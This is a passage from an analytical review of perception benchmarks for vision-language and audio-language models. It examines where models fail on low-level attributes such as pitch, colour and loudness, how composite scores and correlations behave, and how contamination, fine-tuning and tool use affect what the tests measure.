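However, the scores don't fit this description of the method. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 of them inside the ellipse, which gives an overlap of 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 corresponds to only 90 inside the ellipse. All the encoders would be worse than random, which is implausible, since colours inside the ellipse are generally closer to the reference than those outside. The experimenters may have sampled the colours differently. If they spread the points evenly over the sampling circle, at most a quarter would be inside the ellipse. Selecting that share of the points at random would score 0.14 or less, so 0.22 would be better than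 chance.

Even if that question were settled, the score would not measure the smallest colour difference that an encoder registers. The number of selected colours is fixed in advance, so an encoder that hardly responds to colour could score high as long as its small responses had the right pattern. The method also gives every feature its normal weight, whereas a trained readout could pick out the few that respond to colour. The study therefore measures how closely encoders resemble people and doesn't show that colour information is missing.

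### When the encoder does better than the model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their own image encoders on six tasks, including estimating depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The encoders did well, but the full models often performed almost at chance. The researchers then tested three explanations for this gap.

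First, the information might fade on its way through the model. Fu and colleagues took readouts at every layer and found accuracy similar to that of the encoder. This shows that the information survived the projector and remained available inside the backbone, which SonicBench leaves open.

The second possibility was that the models misunderstood the question. The researchers added 1, 5 or 10 lists of numbers to the start of the prompt and trained them to improve the answers. This is a more thorough search than rewording by hand, because the lists don't have to correspond to real words. It helped a little, but most of the gap remained.

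The third explanation was that the backbone did not use the information. According to *Hidden in plain sight*, training the backbone improved the answers more than training the encoder or the projector, and it made the model rely more on the picture and less on options it tended to favour. Before this training, the models' choices partly reflected those they would make without a picture.

The training result is weaker evidence than the readouts. The backbone is usually by far the largest part of such a model, so training it may create a new skill or make up for a fault elsewhere. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models with CLIP-based encoders and found that the backbone can make up for weaker visual features. An improvement after training the backbone therefore shows that the failure can be repaired there,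 even though it may have begun elsewhere.

Other experiments narrow the location further. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examines the "values", the numbers that the backbone computes for each part of a picture and that other positions can draw on. The best of these compared well with strong image encoders at matching points across images. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) locates part of the fault in particular attention heads, the components that select which positions to draw on. Training only the settings that control this selection in those heads raised accuracy on matching tasks by 25 to 28 percentage points, more than training comparable heads did. The training changed which positions the heads drew on, not what the encoder supplied, so the information was probably already present but the model had failed to retrieve it.

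A fault can also arise when the model puts a quantity into words. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained on pictures with up to 49 items gave almost no correct answers for larger numbers, although it could count up to 99 in text. The paper considers whether the model fails to separate the items, to register how many there are, or to connect that amount with the right number, and concludes that it fails at the last step. A similar fault could make a model confuse "louder" and "quieter" even if it registers the difference in volume.

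### Whether vision and hearing fail at the same point

Evidence from both vision and audio indicates that much of the failure arises after the encoder, but only the visual studies locate it in the backbone. In audio, the projector remains a possible cause. Researchers could settle this by repeating the SonicBench readouts on the projector's output and at several layers of the backbone, with classifiers that keep the two clips separate.

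The visual evidence has a different limitation. Tasks such as depth estimation require pictures of scenes or objects, and models may handle plain textures and shapes differently. The squiggle experiment by Shahgir and colleagues is the closest to a low-semantic probe. It also avoids the objection about trained classifiers, since the experimenters compared the model's internal features directly. In that experiment too, most of the loss in accuracy came between the features and the written answer.

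## Comparing the results with ordinary benchmark scores

Wang and colleagues report that scores fall by 47.6% to 82.7% between the reasoning stage of AVI-Bench and its low-semantic stage. These figures are relative drops:

gap = (reasoning score − low-semantic score) / reasoning score

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.06% on reasoning and 36.22% on the low-semantic stage, a gap of 47.6% relative to its reasoning score (32.84 / 69.06). Video-SALMONN scored 39.93% and 6.92%, a relative gap of 82.7%.

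### The gap for all 28 models

The same calculation for every model gives a wider range than the published one, from 28% for NExT-GPT to 94% for ImageBind-LLM. R1-Omni, at 90%, is also outside the published range. The other 25 models are within it, and the median gap is about 68%.

A small relative gap does not necessarily mean good perception. NExT-GPT has the smallest gap because it scored only 14.86% on reasoning, below the roughly 22% expected from guessing according to the chance levels that Wang and colleagues publish. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the largest drop in percentage points, at 41.8, although its relative gap of 67% is close to the median.

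Double confirmation also widens the gap, because only the low-semantic stage has checking questions. Without them, ImageBind-LLM's low-semantic score rises from 1.93% to 20.95%, and its gap shrinks from 94% to 31%. Without the checks, two models also did better on the low-semantic stage than on reasoning, although Wang and colleagues say that none did. NExT-GPT scored 18.07% on the low-semantic stage and 14.86% on reasoning, and R1-Omni scored 15.37% and 11.54%. Both models scored below chance on reasoning, so the difference is a sign of poor reasoning results rather than good perception.

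### What the comparison mixes

The two stages differ in much more than how familiar the material is. In two of the four reasoning tasks, the model must judge whether something is really present in a clip when sound and picture may conflict. In another, it answers questions about musical performances, and in the last, it draws a box around an object in every frame. The box task is scored by average overlap with the correct boxes, not by the percentage of right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 35.08% on that task. Without it, the model's reasoning average would be 80.4% and its gap 55%.

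Chance levels also differ. Correcting for guessing widens the gap, even though some reasoning tasks have only three options. The table shows the gap in per cent for five models. The last column uses the published chance levels and, as Wang and colleagues do, counts below-chance results as zero.

| Model | With the check | Without the check | Without the check, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
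| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 41 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 39 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 58 | 36 | 69 |
| Human-Omni 7B | 66 | 27 | 67 |
| Video-SALMONN | 83 | 51 | 100 |

The correction starts from the scores without the check because the published chance levels don't apply to the stricter rule.

Correcting for chance lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning score from 69% to 63% and its low-semantic score from 41% to 22%. The low-semantic score falls more because it was much closer to chance. Video-SALMONN's gap reaches 100% because all three of its low-semantic scores are below the published chance levels.

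Some of those baseline levels are doubtful, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap remains under any reasonable choice. It is 59% with baselines of 16% for the joint questions, 25% for the sound questions and 50% for the reasoning tasks that offer "not sure". It is 70% with the published baselines if negative scores are not rounded up to zero.

The gap is very uneven across the senses, though. After the correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 51% on the visual items, 14% on the sound items and zero on the joint items. If the low-semantic stage had contained only pictures and videos, the model's gap would have been about 20%.

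Gemini 2.5 Pro can often tell whether an ordinary sound is present, so weak hearing in general does not explain why it did little better than guessing on the low-semantic sounds. When Wang and colleagues removed the pictures from one of the reasoning tasks, leaving a question about sound alone, the model still scored 79.20%, or 69% after the correction. But the questions differed as well as the sounds, and deciding whether a dog is barking takes less precision than comparing two pitches.

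Human scores provide a rough check on difficulty. The six participants averaged 97.7% on the three reasoning tasks they tried and 89.7% on the low-semantic stage. The low-semantic items may therefore be slightly harder or less clear, but not nearly enough to explain the models' results.

Isolating unfamiliarity would take the control with three conditions, but AVI-Bench has no separate score for the middle one, attribute questions about ordinary clips.

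### Why the ranking can stay the same

Although every model but two or three lost a large share of its score, the models that did well on ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the low-semantic ones. Wang and colleagues measured this with Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a model's scores on two stages, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those scores over all models. The low-semantic scores correlate at 0.856 with perception, 0.725 with understanding and 0.820 with reasoning. They also correlate at 0.901 with the overall average, but this correlation is inflated because the low-semantic score makes up a quarter of that average.

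The size of the drop has no effect on r. Suppose three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on reasoning and 20%, 25% and 30% on low-semantic items. Each score falls by half, a gap of 50%, but the correlation is a perfect 1 because the models keep their relative positions.

For the actual 28 models, the best-fitting straight line is roughly

low-semantic score = 0.47 × reasoning score − 5.5

with a typical error of about 5 points. (The printed scores give a correlation of 0.83, slightly more than the published 0.820.) That error matters when the candidates are close. Qwen-Omni-Turbo, GPT-4o and Ola all scored between 56.8% and 57.0% on reasoning, but their low-semantic scores were 25.5%, 16.8% and 17.1%.

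The correlation mostly reflects the gap between the strongest and weakest models. Among the 11 of 28 models that scored between 38% and 52% on reasoning, the correlation between reasoning and low-semantic scores is only 0.04. Reasoning scores are therefore almost no help in predicting which of these 11 models will handle low-semantic input better.

The differences between the three correlations are also too small to interpret. With 28 models, the margin of error around 0.820 runs from about 0.64 to 0.91. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when several come from the same family. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen-Omni-Turbo have nearly identical scores throughout.

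### What other benchmarks lead us to expect

Correlations of this size are normal between tests of language models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73. The factor common to those tests correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found an average correlation of 0.56. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

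A newer or larger model usually has more training data, a stronger backbone and better control of its answer format, all of which help on almost any test. These advantages could produce the AVI-Bench correlations even if judging pitch and reasoning about a film clip had nothing else in common, so the correlations don't show that one ability depends on the other.

Some results do not fit the general pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number that predicts most benchmark scores well, but also describes a group of models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares how 12 benchmarks rank models, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and so is not affected by how hard each test is. BLINK, which turns classic computer-vision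 tasks into questions about pictures, had the most distinctive ranking. Tests of basic perception can evidently rank models differently from other tests, although AVI-Bench's low-semantic stage mostly did not.

Newer models with similar totals can have different strengths, so a total alone can mislead a buyer. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% and Qwen-3.8-Max 63.9%. Qwen did better at reading text in pictures (62.7% against 58.0%), while Astra did better at counting (27.5% against 22.9%). Qwen's pictures were resized, so these results compare complete set-ups, not just the models. The benchmark also leaves out questions that models already found easy, so its totals are a poor guide to how often the models fail on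 ordinary pictures, and the differences between the models' strengths are more useful.

A buyer can use ordinary benchmark scores to make a shortlist, because a model that is weak on everything is unlikely to be good at low-semantic tasks. The final choice needs a test of the specific ability the job requires, and the buyer should consider each model's absolute score as well as its rank. If the job requires telling two tones apart 95% of the time, the top-ranked model may still be too inaccurate to use.

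The choice of model also depends on which sense the job needs. IXC2.5-OL beat Video-LLaMA2 by 11 points on reasoning but scored only about half as much on the low-semantic stage (10.28% against 20.34%). Video-LLaMA2's lead there came from the sound and joint items. On the visual items, IXC2.5-OL scored 25.43% and Video-LLaMA2 scored 15.06%, so IXC2.5-OL is still the better of the two for inspecting surfaces by camera.

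### How the combined score works

The combined score D, by which Wang and colleagues rank the models, starts with a score F for the familiar stages of perception, understanding and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 64.20% on these stages. A penalty for imbalance between sound and vision reduces this by about 2%, to 62.80. A second penalty applies if reasoning, corrected for guessing, is higher than the weaker of perception and understanding, on the idea that strong reasoning without matching perception is suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected scores are about 63 for reasoning and 52 for perception, a gap of 18% of the reasoning score. The penalty is half that percentage, which brings F to 57.08.

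The low-semantic score S gets the same penalty for imbalance. With A for the sound score and V for the visual score, the multiplier is

1 − |A − V| / (A + V) = 2 × min(A, V) / (A + V)

In other words, it is the weaker sense divided by the average of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an A of 29.48 and a V of 62.67, so the multiplier is 58.96 / 92.15, or 0.64. Its S of 36.22 becomes a penalised score U of about 23.2. The harmonic mean of F and U then gives

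D = 2 × 57.08 × 23.17 / (57.08 + 23.17) ≈ 32.97

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would be about 40.

One near-zero sense cost GPT-4o almost its whole score, and the algebra shows why. S is the average of A, V and the joint score J, so if sound is the weaker sense,

U = (2A / 3) × (1 + J / (A + V))

If A is zero, U is zero no matter how high the vision score is. D is then zero too, because it is a harmonic mean and cannot be more than twice U. Five of the 28 models have a combined score of exactly zero, and all five scored zero on the sound items. One of them, X-Instruct-BLIP, got 15.14% of the sound items right without the checking question. If all its low-semantic scores had been taken without the check, its D would have been about 15.

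Phi-4-Multimodal scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the visual items (33.26% against 31.51%), but only 1.59% on sound. Its combined score is 2.05, compared with 25.89 for Qwen. That score is reasonable for someone who needs a model to handle both images and sound, but it would badly mislead someone who only needs it for images.

When vision is the stronger sense, V appears only in the formula's denominator, so better vision lowers a model's score and could lower its ranking. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 100% on the visual items, with its other scores unchanged, its U would have fallen from 23.2 to 22.2. If its visual score had dropped to 29.48%, matching its sound score, U would have risen to 25.2 and D from 33.0 to 34.9.

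The harmonic mean of A and V gives more weight to the weaker sense without a penalty, and it never falls when either score improves. Publishing A, V and J separately is better still, because readers can then apply weights that suit their purpose.

### Whether DeafTest predicts wider ability

Gong and colleagues looked for a link between basic hearing and harder tasks by giving models two tests, DeafTest and AV-Odyssey. AV-Odyssey has 4,555 four-option questions that combine sound with pictures or video, such as matching a roar to one of four animals or a piece of music to a dance. *AV-Odyssey Bench* (2024), the earlier version, proposed the link as a hypothesis. In the 2026 version, Gong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.945 between scores on the two tests and describe basic hearing as a bottleneck for reasoning.

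That figure comes from eight points, seven for models and one for the expected result of random guessing. Reka Core and GPT-4o were tested on both benchmarks but are not in the calculation. Dropping the guessing point hardly changes the result, but adding the two missing models lowers it to about 0.85. GPT-4o could reasonably be left out because it had to be run as a cascade on AV-Odyssey, but it is also the most informative exception. It scored 55.8% on DeafTest, close to chance, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 81.5%, yet the better version of GPT-4o matched Qwen on AV-Odyssey at 34.5%.

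Gong and colleagues found stronger correlations for pitch (0.94) and loudness (0.89) than for duration (0.78) and counting (0.63). They suggest that pitch and loudness matter more for understanding sound. A simpler explanation is that the models form two groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 86% or more on both pitch and loudness, while the other five models in the calculation scored 62% or less. Those two also ranked first and second of the seven on AV-Odyssey, so any skill that separated these two newer models from the older ones would have produced a high correlation.

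Other results give better evidence that difficulty understanding sound lowers the models' scores. When the experimenters replaced the sound in 300 of the AV-Odyssey questions with a correct written description, GPT-4o scored 73.33%. When they replaced the pictures with correct descriptions instead, it scored 47.33%. They also examined 104 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes and attributed 63% to misunderstanding the sound, 10% to misunderstanding the picture and 13% to reasoning errors.

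But the hearing involved is mostly recognition. Nearly half of the AV-Odyssey questions are about identifying, for example, the instrument, bird, vehicle or singer in a recording. In one of the published mistakes, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a lion's roar for an elephant. A written description containing the word "lion" identifies the source but gives no information about pitch or loudness. The experiment therefore supports a link between recognising sounds and answering questions about them, but it doesn't establish what role loudness and pitch play.

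The two people who took both tests scored 100% on a sample of DeafTest but only 47.7% on a sample of AV-Odyssey, barely more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.4%. Perfect basic hearing evidently doesn't help much with identifying an unfamiliar bird or gun. DeafTest could quickly screen for models with poor hearing. A high score is less informative, now that some models are close to the maximum on three of its four tasks.

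### Weak generalisation or weak attribute perception

A model that perceives well only on familiar material would show a gap like the one in AVI-Bench, but so would a model that is poor at attribute questions on any material. Comparing one model's results across suites helps to separate these explanations, and there are results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on three of the sound tests. After correction for guessing, it scored about 63% on the plain sounds of DeafTest, 30% on the edited everyday recordings that Sun and colleagues used in SonicBench, and between 8% and 14% on the sound items of AVI-Bench without the check.

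The higher score on plain sounds again suggests that the size of the difference and the form of the question matter more than whether the sound resembles ordinary recordings. The low AVI-Bench score can't count as separate evidence of poor generalisation, because the sizes of the differences in its items are unknown.

The evidence from vision supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because tests with solid versions of flat shapes gave mixed results. Models also make mistakes about attributes in pictures from the web. On the colour questions in HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.4% and Qwen-3.8-Max 69.2%, even with three attempts. Su and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, so these figures show only that strong models still make such mistakes on recognisable material.

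The evidence therefore favours weak attribute perception, in the practical sense that a model often fails to report a property correctly. Weak generalisation probably contributes in some cases, most clearly in Audio Flamingo Next, which named notes well only at the length used in its training. The published scores for the 28 models in AVI-Bench are compatible with unfamiliarity having a large effect or none.

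## Retesting after training, with new models and with tools

If models do badly on attribute questions mainly because they lack practice, developers can train them on such questions, and published probes make that easy. Once a suite is online, its files and answers may end up in a later model's training data. Developers can also create similar items. A program that draws the pictures can label each one with the right answer, producing tens of thousands of training examples with little effort. A high score after such training may show only that the model has learned one kind of item.

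Developers have good reasons to train on this sort of material. *VisionFoundry* (2026), which uses synthetic images to teach visual perception, starts from the concern that natural photographs and captions may not cover enough combinations of basic visual properties. A test can also overlap with training data by coincidence. *PitchBench* notes that two other audio suites, AIR-Bench and CMI-Bench, test pitch with four-second notes from NSynth, which Nvidia used to train Audio Flamingo Next. A good score on either suite could therefore overstate how well that model recognizes pitch in general.

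### Making new items from the same code

The usual defence is to generate new items with the same program. Sun and colleagues released a toolbox with SonicBench for this purpose. The user supplies one or two short clips, chooses an attribute and a kind of task, and gets back new audio with questions and answers. The PitchBench package also generates all its sounds from code, and records the settings and result for every item.

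The package uses fixed random seeds, so running it unchanged reproduces the published sounds. For some tasks, changing the seed is not enough. The basic note-naming task, for example, combines 61 notes with 19 sound sources, and a developer could generate and train on all 1,159 recordings. The evaluator has to change something the training may not have covered, such as the length of the note, its tuning or its position in the clip.

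Altering the test items can reveal that a model's skill is narrow. In *PitchBench*, Audio Flamingo Next named 33.3% of clean notes correctly. Its score fell to 2.4–7.1% when 10 to 50 seconds of silence came before the note, and to 15.5% when the notes were slightly out of tune but still closest to the same standard note. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus scored 90.5% on clean notes and stayed above 83% with either change.

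New items may also be harder than the old ones by accident, particularly if nobody has checked them as carefully. An evaluator can test for this with a model that predates the suite. Suppose the older model scores 60% on both sets, and a newer one scores 90% on the published items and 70% on the new ones. Because the older model does equally well on both sets, the newer model's 20-point drop probably comes from exposure to the published items or close copies of them.

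### What training achieves

Ghosh and colleagues generated 60,000 training examples for Percept-V, 2,000 for each of its 30 tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. They then tested it on the original Percept-V pictures and on two suites that it had not trained on. CV-Bench asks about objects and distances in real scenes, and ColorBench tests colour perception. The table shows the scores in per cent after training different parts of the model:

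| Part trained | Percept-V | CV-Bench | ColorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 73.9 | 46.3 |
| Projector | 25.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Image encoder | 75.8 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| Language backbone | 82.6 | 58.9 | 44.6 |
| All three | 84.3 | 77.6 | 46.0 |

The gain on Percept-V is large, and better formatting explains little of it. Before training, the model broke the answer format on about 4% of all items, so fixing them all could have added at most about 4 points. The model also improved on the more crowded half of the pictures, from 6.4% to 75.3%.

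Very little of this carried over to other benchmarks. Training the whole model raised its CV-Bench score by less than 4 points and left its ColorBench score about the same. Ghosh and colleagues add that the model did not forget its earlier skills. That is true of the fully trained version, but the version with only the backbone trained lost 15 points on CV-Bench, even though its Percept-V score was nearly as high.

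Kanade and Ganu trained the same base model on about 67,000 new examples in the style of *Do You See Me*, and it improved much less. They report that its average rose from 40.9% to 51.8%, although the seven scores they list after training average 54.3%. Its score for finding an exact match among altered shapes rose from 50.4% to 93.0%, close to the human score of 98.1%. Its score for reading faint letters rose only from 3.0% to 13.3%, and its score for counting shapes of a given colour fell from 81.9% to 60.8%.

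Kanade and Ganu conclude that adding more data like the benchmark is not enough to overcome basic limits in perception. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because Ghosh and colleagues reached 83.4% on Percept-V. Both groups used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference. The fall on the colour task is also odd for a model just trained on the benchmark's tasks. The tasks may have interfered with each other, or something may have been wrong with the training data.

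Adding worked examples to the prompt, which is easier than training a model, lowered scores on Percept-V. With one example per task, GPT-4o's average over the seven visual skills fell from 29.3% to 17.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 52.3% to 44.4%. With three examples, Gemini scored 21.5%. Ghosh and colleagues found that the models confused details of the example with those of the picture they had to judge. Evaluators who add examples to explain a task should also report the score without them.

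*VocalGrad* (2026) tested whether training on physical attributes of sound helps a model recognise emotion in speech. The experimenters fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on clips that differed in volume or vocal pitch, then tested it on MELD, a collection of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. They measured macro-F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights every emotion equally. The score fell from 41.3 to 37.7 after training on volume, and to 34.2 after training on pitch. The pitch-trained model changed 25.8% of the original model's "neutral" labels to "joyful". It may have learned to pay more attention to pitch and then interpreted high voices as happy.

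### A classifier that matches people at one task

A model doesn't need general vision to match human sensitivity on a probe either. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a very simple image classifier learned to judge scatterplots about as finely as people do. The task was to pick which of two plots had the higher correlation, meaning which cloud of dots lay closer to a straight line. Each plot had 100 black dots and no axes or labels.

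The classifier never worked with the dots' coordinates. A fixed model of early human vision first reduced each plot to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly the image contains edges of a given direction and size. Reda and colleagues then subtracted one plot's statistics from the other's,

Δφ = φ(left) − φ(right)

and trained a linear classifier to name the plot with the higher correlation from Δφ alone. For each of six starting correlations, from 0.3 to 0.8, they used 2,000 training pairs. The right answers came from the data behind the plots, so the classifier never saw a human judgement.

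They tested it on new plots and fitted psychometric curves, much as one would for a person. Its just-noticeable differences (JNDs) fell within or right next to the margins of error of the human averages at all six starting points. At a correlation of about 0.4, for example, both JNDs were roughly 0.1. Both also became more sensitive as the correlation rose. (Reda and colleagues link this to Weber's law, which fits if one measures how far a plot is from a perfect line.)

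Reda and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge correlation from the overall texture of a plot instead of reading off individual dots. The result is also a useful warning about interpreting probes, because the classifier has human-like JNDs for one property but can't name a colour or count to three. It was also tested only on plots drawn in the same style as its training plots, with filled dots of the same size. Reda and colleagues point out that outlined dots can give an image quite different statistics, so an obvious next step is to redraw the test plots with outlined dots. If the classifier's JNDs rose sharply while people's stayed the same, it would have learned to judge correlation only in one style of plot.

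### Telling a learned item type from a general skill

The same idea gives a general test. An evaluator trains a model on one family of stimuli, for example comparing the pitch of pure tones that last one second, and then tests it on items at increasing distance from the training:

1. new pure tones of the same length
2. the same pitch question about longer tones, flutes and voices
3. questions about another attribute, such as loudness
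4. ordinary tasks, such as transcribing speech and recognising emotion

A model that has learned only the item type will improve at the first step but hardly at all at the second. A model that has learned to judge pitch should also improve with flutes and voices. Improvement at the third step would suggest a broader gain, perhaps in comparing two sounds. The fourth step checks whether training has damaged the model's other abilities.

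Raw gains are hard to compare when the starting scores differ, so it helps to divide each gain by the room for improvement:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

For Ghosh and colleagues' fully trained model, g is 0.81 on Percept-V, 0.14 on CV-Bench and about −0.01 on ColorBench. By this measure too, most of the learning did not transfer beyond the suite.

However, they trained the model on all 30 Percept-V tasks at once, so the untrained tests differed from the training in both the pictures and the questions. Training on 20 of the tasks and testing on the other 10 would show whether the model had learned anything about drawn shapes in general. The evaluator also needs a second copy of the model, trained for as long on the same pictures but with an unrelated task. If that copy improves as much on the untrained items, the gain comes from something other than learning the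 attribute, such as familiarity with the drawing style.

Testing a model on one untrained task is not enough to judge how well training transfers. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three open models on individual perception tasks and measured the effect on others, using 13 tasks in all. Training on one task improved performance on some of the others and worsened it on some. The squiggle training by Shahgir and colleagues also made a model far better at mazes. An evaluator who tested only mazes could reach the opposite conclusion about the value of training from one who tested only ColorBench.

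### Comparing generations of models

Newer models generally do better on the same items, as Gemini did on the pitch task in DeafTest. On SonicBench, the overall score rose from 65% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 72% for Qwen3-Omni. An overall gain can conceal large differences between tasks, as two generations of Alibaba's image models show on Percept-V:

| Percept-V task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
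| Locating circles by colour | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Reading numbered shapes | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| Counting circles | 42.5 | 54.5 |
| Mirror images | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| Sorting circles | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| All 30 tasks | 18.1 | 34.5 |

The biggest gain is on a grid task. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that newer models do well on grids because developers often use grid puzzles to train visual reasoning. If so, part of the progress comes from learning one type of item. Qwen3-VL-8B's lower scores on the last two tasks may reflect formatting errors rather than worse vision, because it broke the answer format in about 12% of all items, compared with 4% for the older model. Unlike the older model, it also reasons in writing before it answers, so the comparison changes both the model and the way it answers.

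A test can change between model generations. An early version of *PitchBench* gave Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus an average of 47.7%, and the revised version gives the same model 53.9%. One reason is that the revised version gives credit for individual notes on the hardest tasks, in which a model has to follow one voice among several. The early version required the whole sequence to be right, and every model scored zero on those tasks. Comparing an older model's score on the early version with a newer model's score on the revised one would therefore overstate progress.

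Prompt wording matters just as much. PitchBench tested 30 prompts on the same 183 recordings of single notes. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus averaged 41.1% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points, although it scores above 90% when it may answer in any of three notations. Much of that spread comes from the notation requested. On a larger set of recordings, the model scored 74.0% when asked for letter names and 33.8% when asked for a frequency in hertz. A retest therefore needs to use the same items, prompt and scoring rule as the original, and preferably rerun the older model alongside the new one.

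The revised PitchBench results are also among the newest for omni-modal models on any of these suites. They show how uneven current models are. Gemini 3.1 Pro is strong on many ordinary tasks, but its average score was less than half that of Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus.

### Models that can run code

Many current models can write and run programs, which makes some probes trivial. A program can find the colour of a patch by averaging its pixels. It can find the pitch of a pure tone with a Fourier transform, which separates frequencies 1 hertz apart if the tone lasts a second. The next semitone above 1,000 hertz is 59 hertz away, so the program will hardly ever be wrong. Code would not solve every task, though. The signal-processing system in PitchBench beat every model at naming single notes but did much worse than Qwen on the Bach chorales.

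None of the suites discussed here compares models with and without such measuring tools. The closest is an experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, in which outlining the moving speckles let GPT-4o name much of the hidden content. But the researchers chose and ran the outlining program, so the result doesn't show whether a model would choose to do this itself.

Kanade and Ganu asked models to redraw each picture as SVG, a text format that describes shapes and their positions, and then to answer the question using only that text. Averaged over the seven tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 42% to 25% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 34%. The text contained any mistakes the model had made in looking at the picture, and probably some new ones from writing it. A measuring program, by contrast, reads the original file, so it doesn't depend on the model's perception.

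Whether to allow tools depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To claim that a model can hear pitch, the evaluator should turn tools off and check the logs, because some services may crop images or run code automatically. To claim that a system can sort recordings by pitch, the evaluator should allow tools, since users will have them too. Evaluators should ideally report both scores, because a developer can use the difference to decide whether to work on perception or on getting the model to use its tools.

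Tools also change what an item tests. With tools, a question about pitch tests whether the model chooses to measure the pitch, writes working code and reads the result correctly. Some tasks, such as responding to a live conversation, leave no time for that. In others, the model has to perceive quite a lot before it can measure anything. For example, it must find two coats in a street photograph before it can compare their colours.

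### Whether such stimuli matter in use

A critic can reasonably object that failures on such items have little practical importance, since hardly anyone asks an assistant which of two gratings is finer. The training results give this objection some support. A model's Percept-V score rose from 18% to 84% while its answers about real scenes barely improved, so poor perception of drawn shapes was probably not what limited those answers.

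Sun and colleagues reply that a machine acting in the real world has to infer urgency or danger from cues such as pitch, tempo and direction, even when nobody is speaking. That is plausible, but they give it as a reason for building SonicBench and don't test it. The *VocalGrad* result is a reason for caution. Emotional speech depends on pitch and loudness, yet training a model on those attributes made it worse at recognising emotion. The experimenters trained on one attribute at a time, so broader training might still help.

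The reply is much stronger for jobs that consist of judging the attribute. A music tutor has to recognize which note a student played, however well it explains harmony. Real instruments also drift out of tune, and that same change halved Audio Flamingo Next's score. Charts are another example. The scatterplot classifier judged correlation from texture-like statistics alone, so reading a chart can depend on the same kind of information as comparing two plain textures.

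Kanade and Ganu gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 150 picture puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. It solved 41%, but they found visual mistakes in its explanations for 29% of the correct answers. This doesn't necessarily show that a model can manage without seeing accurately. If each puzzle had five options, about a third of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, which will often come with faulty descriptions. Even when the answer is correct, a user who also relies on a faulty explanation would be misled.

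An evaluator can test relevance directly by changing only the physical cue in material from the job. Suppose a model has to warn staff when a pump is failing, and failing pumps run at a higher pitch. The evaluator could take recordings of healthy pumps, raise the pitch by measured amounts, and see when the model's answer changes. If it never changes, the model is not using a cue that the job depends on, and a pitch probe can help find out why.
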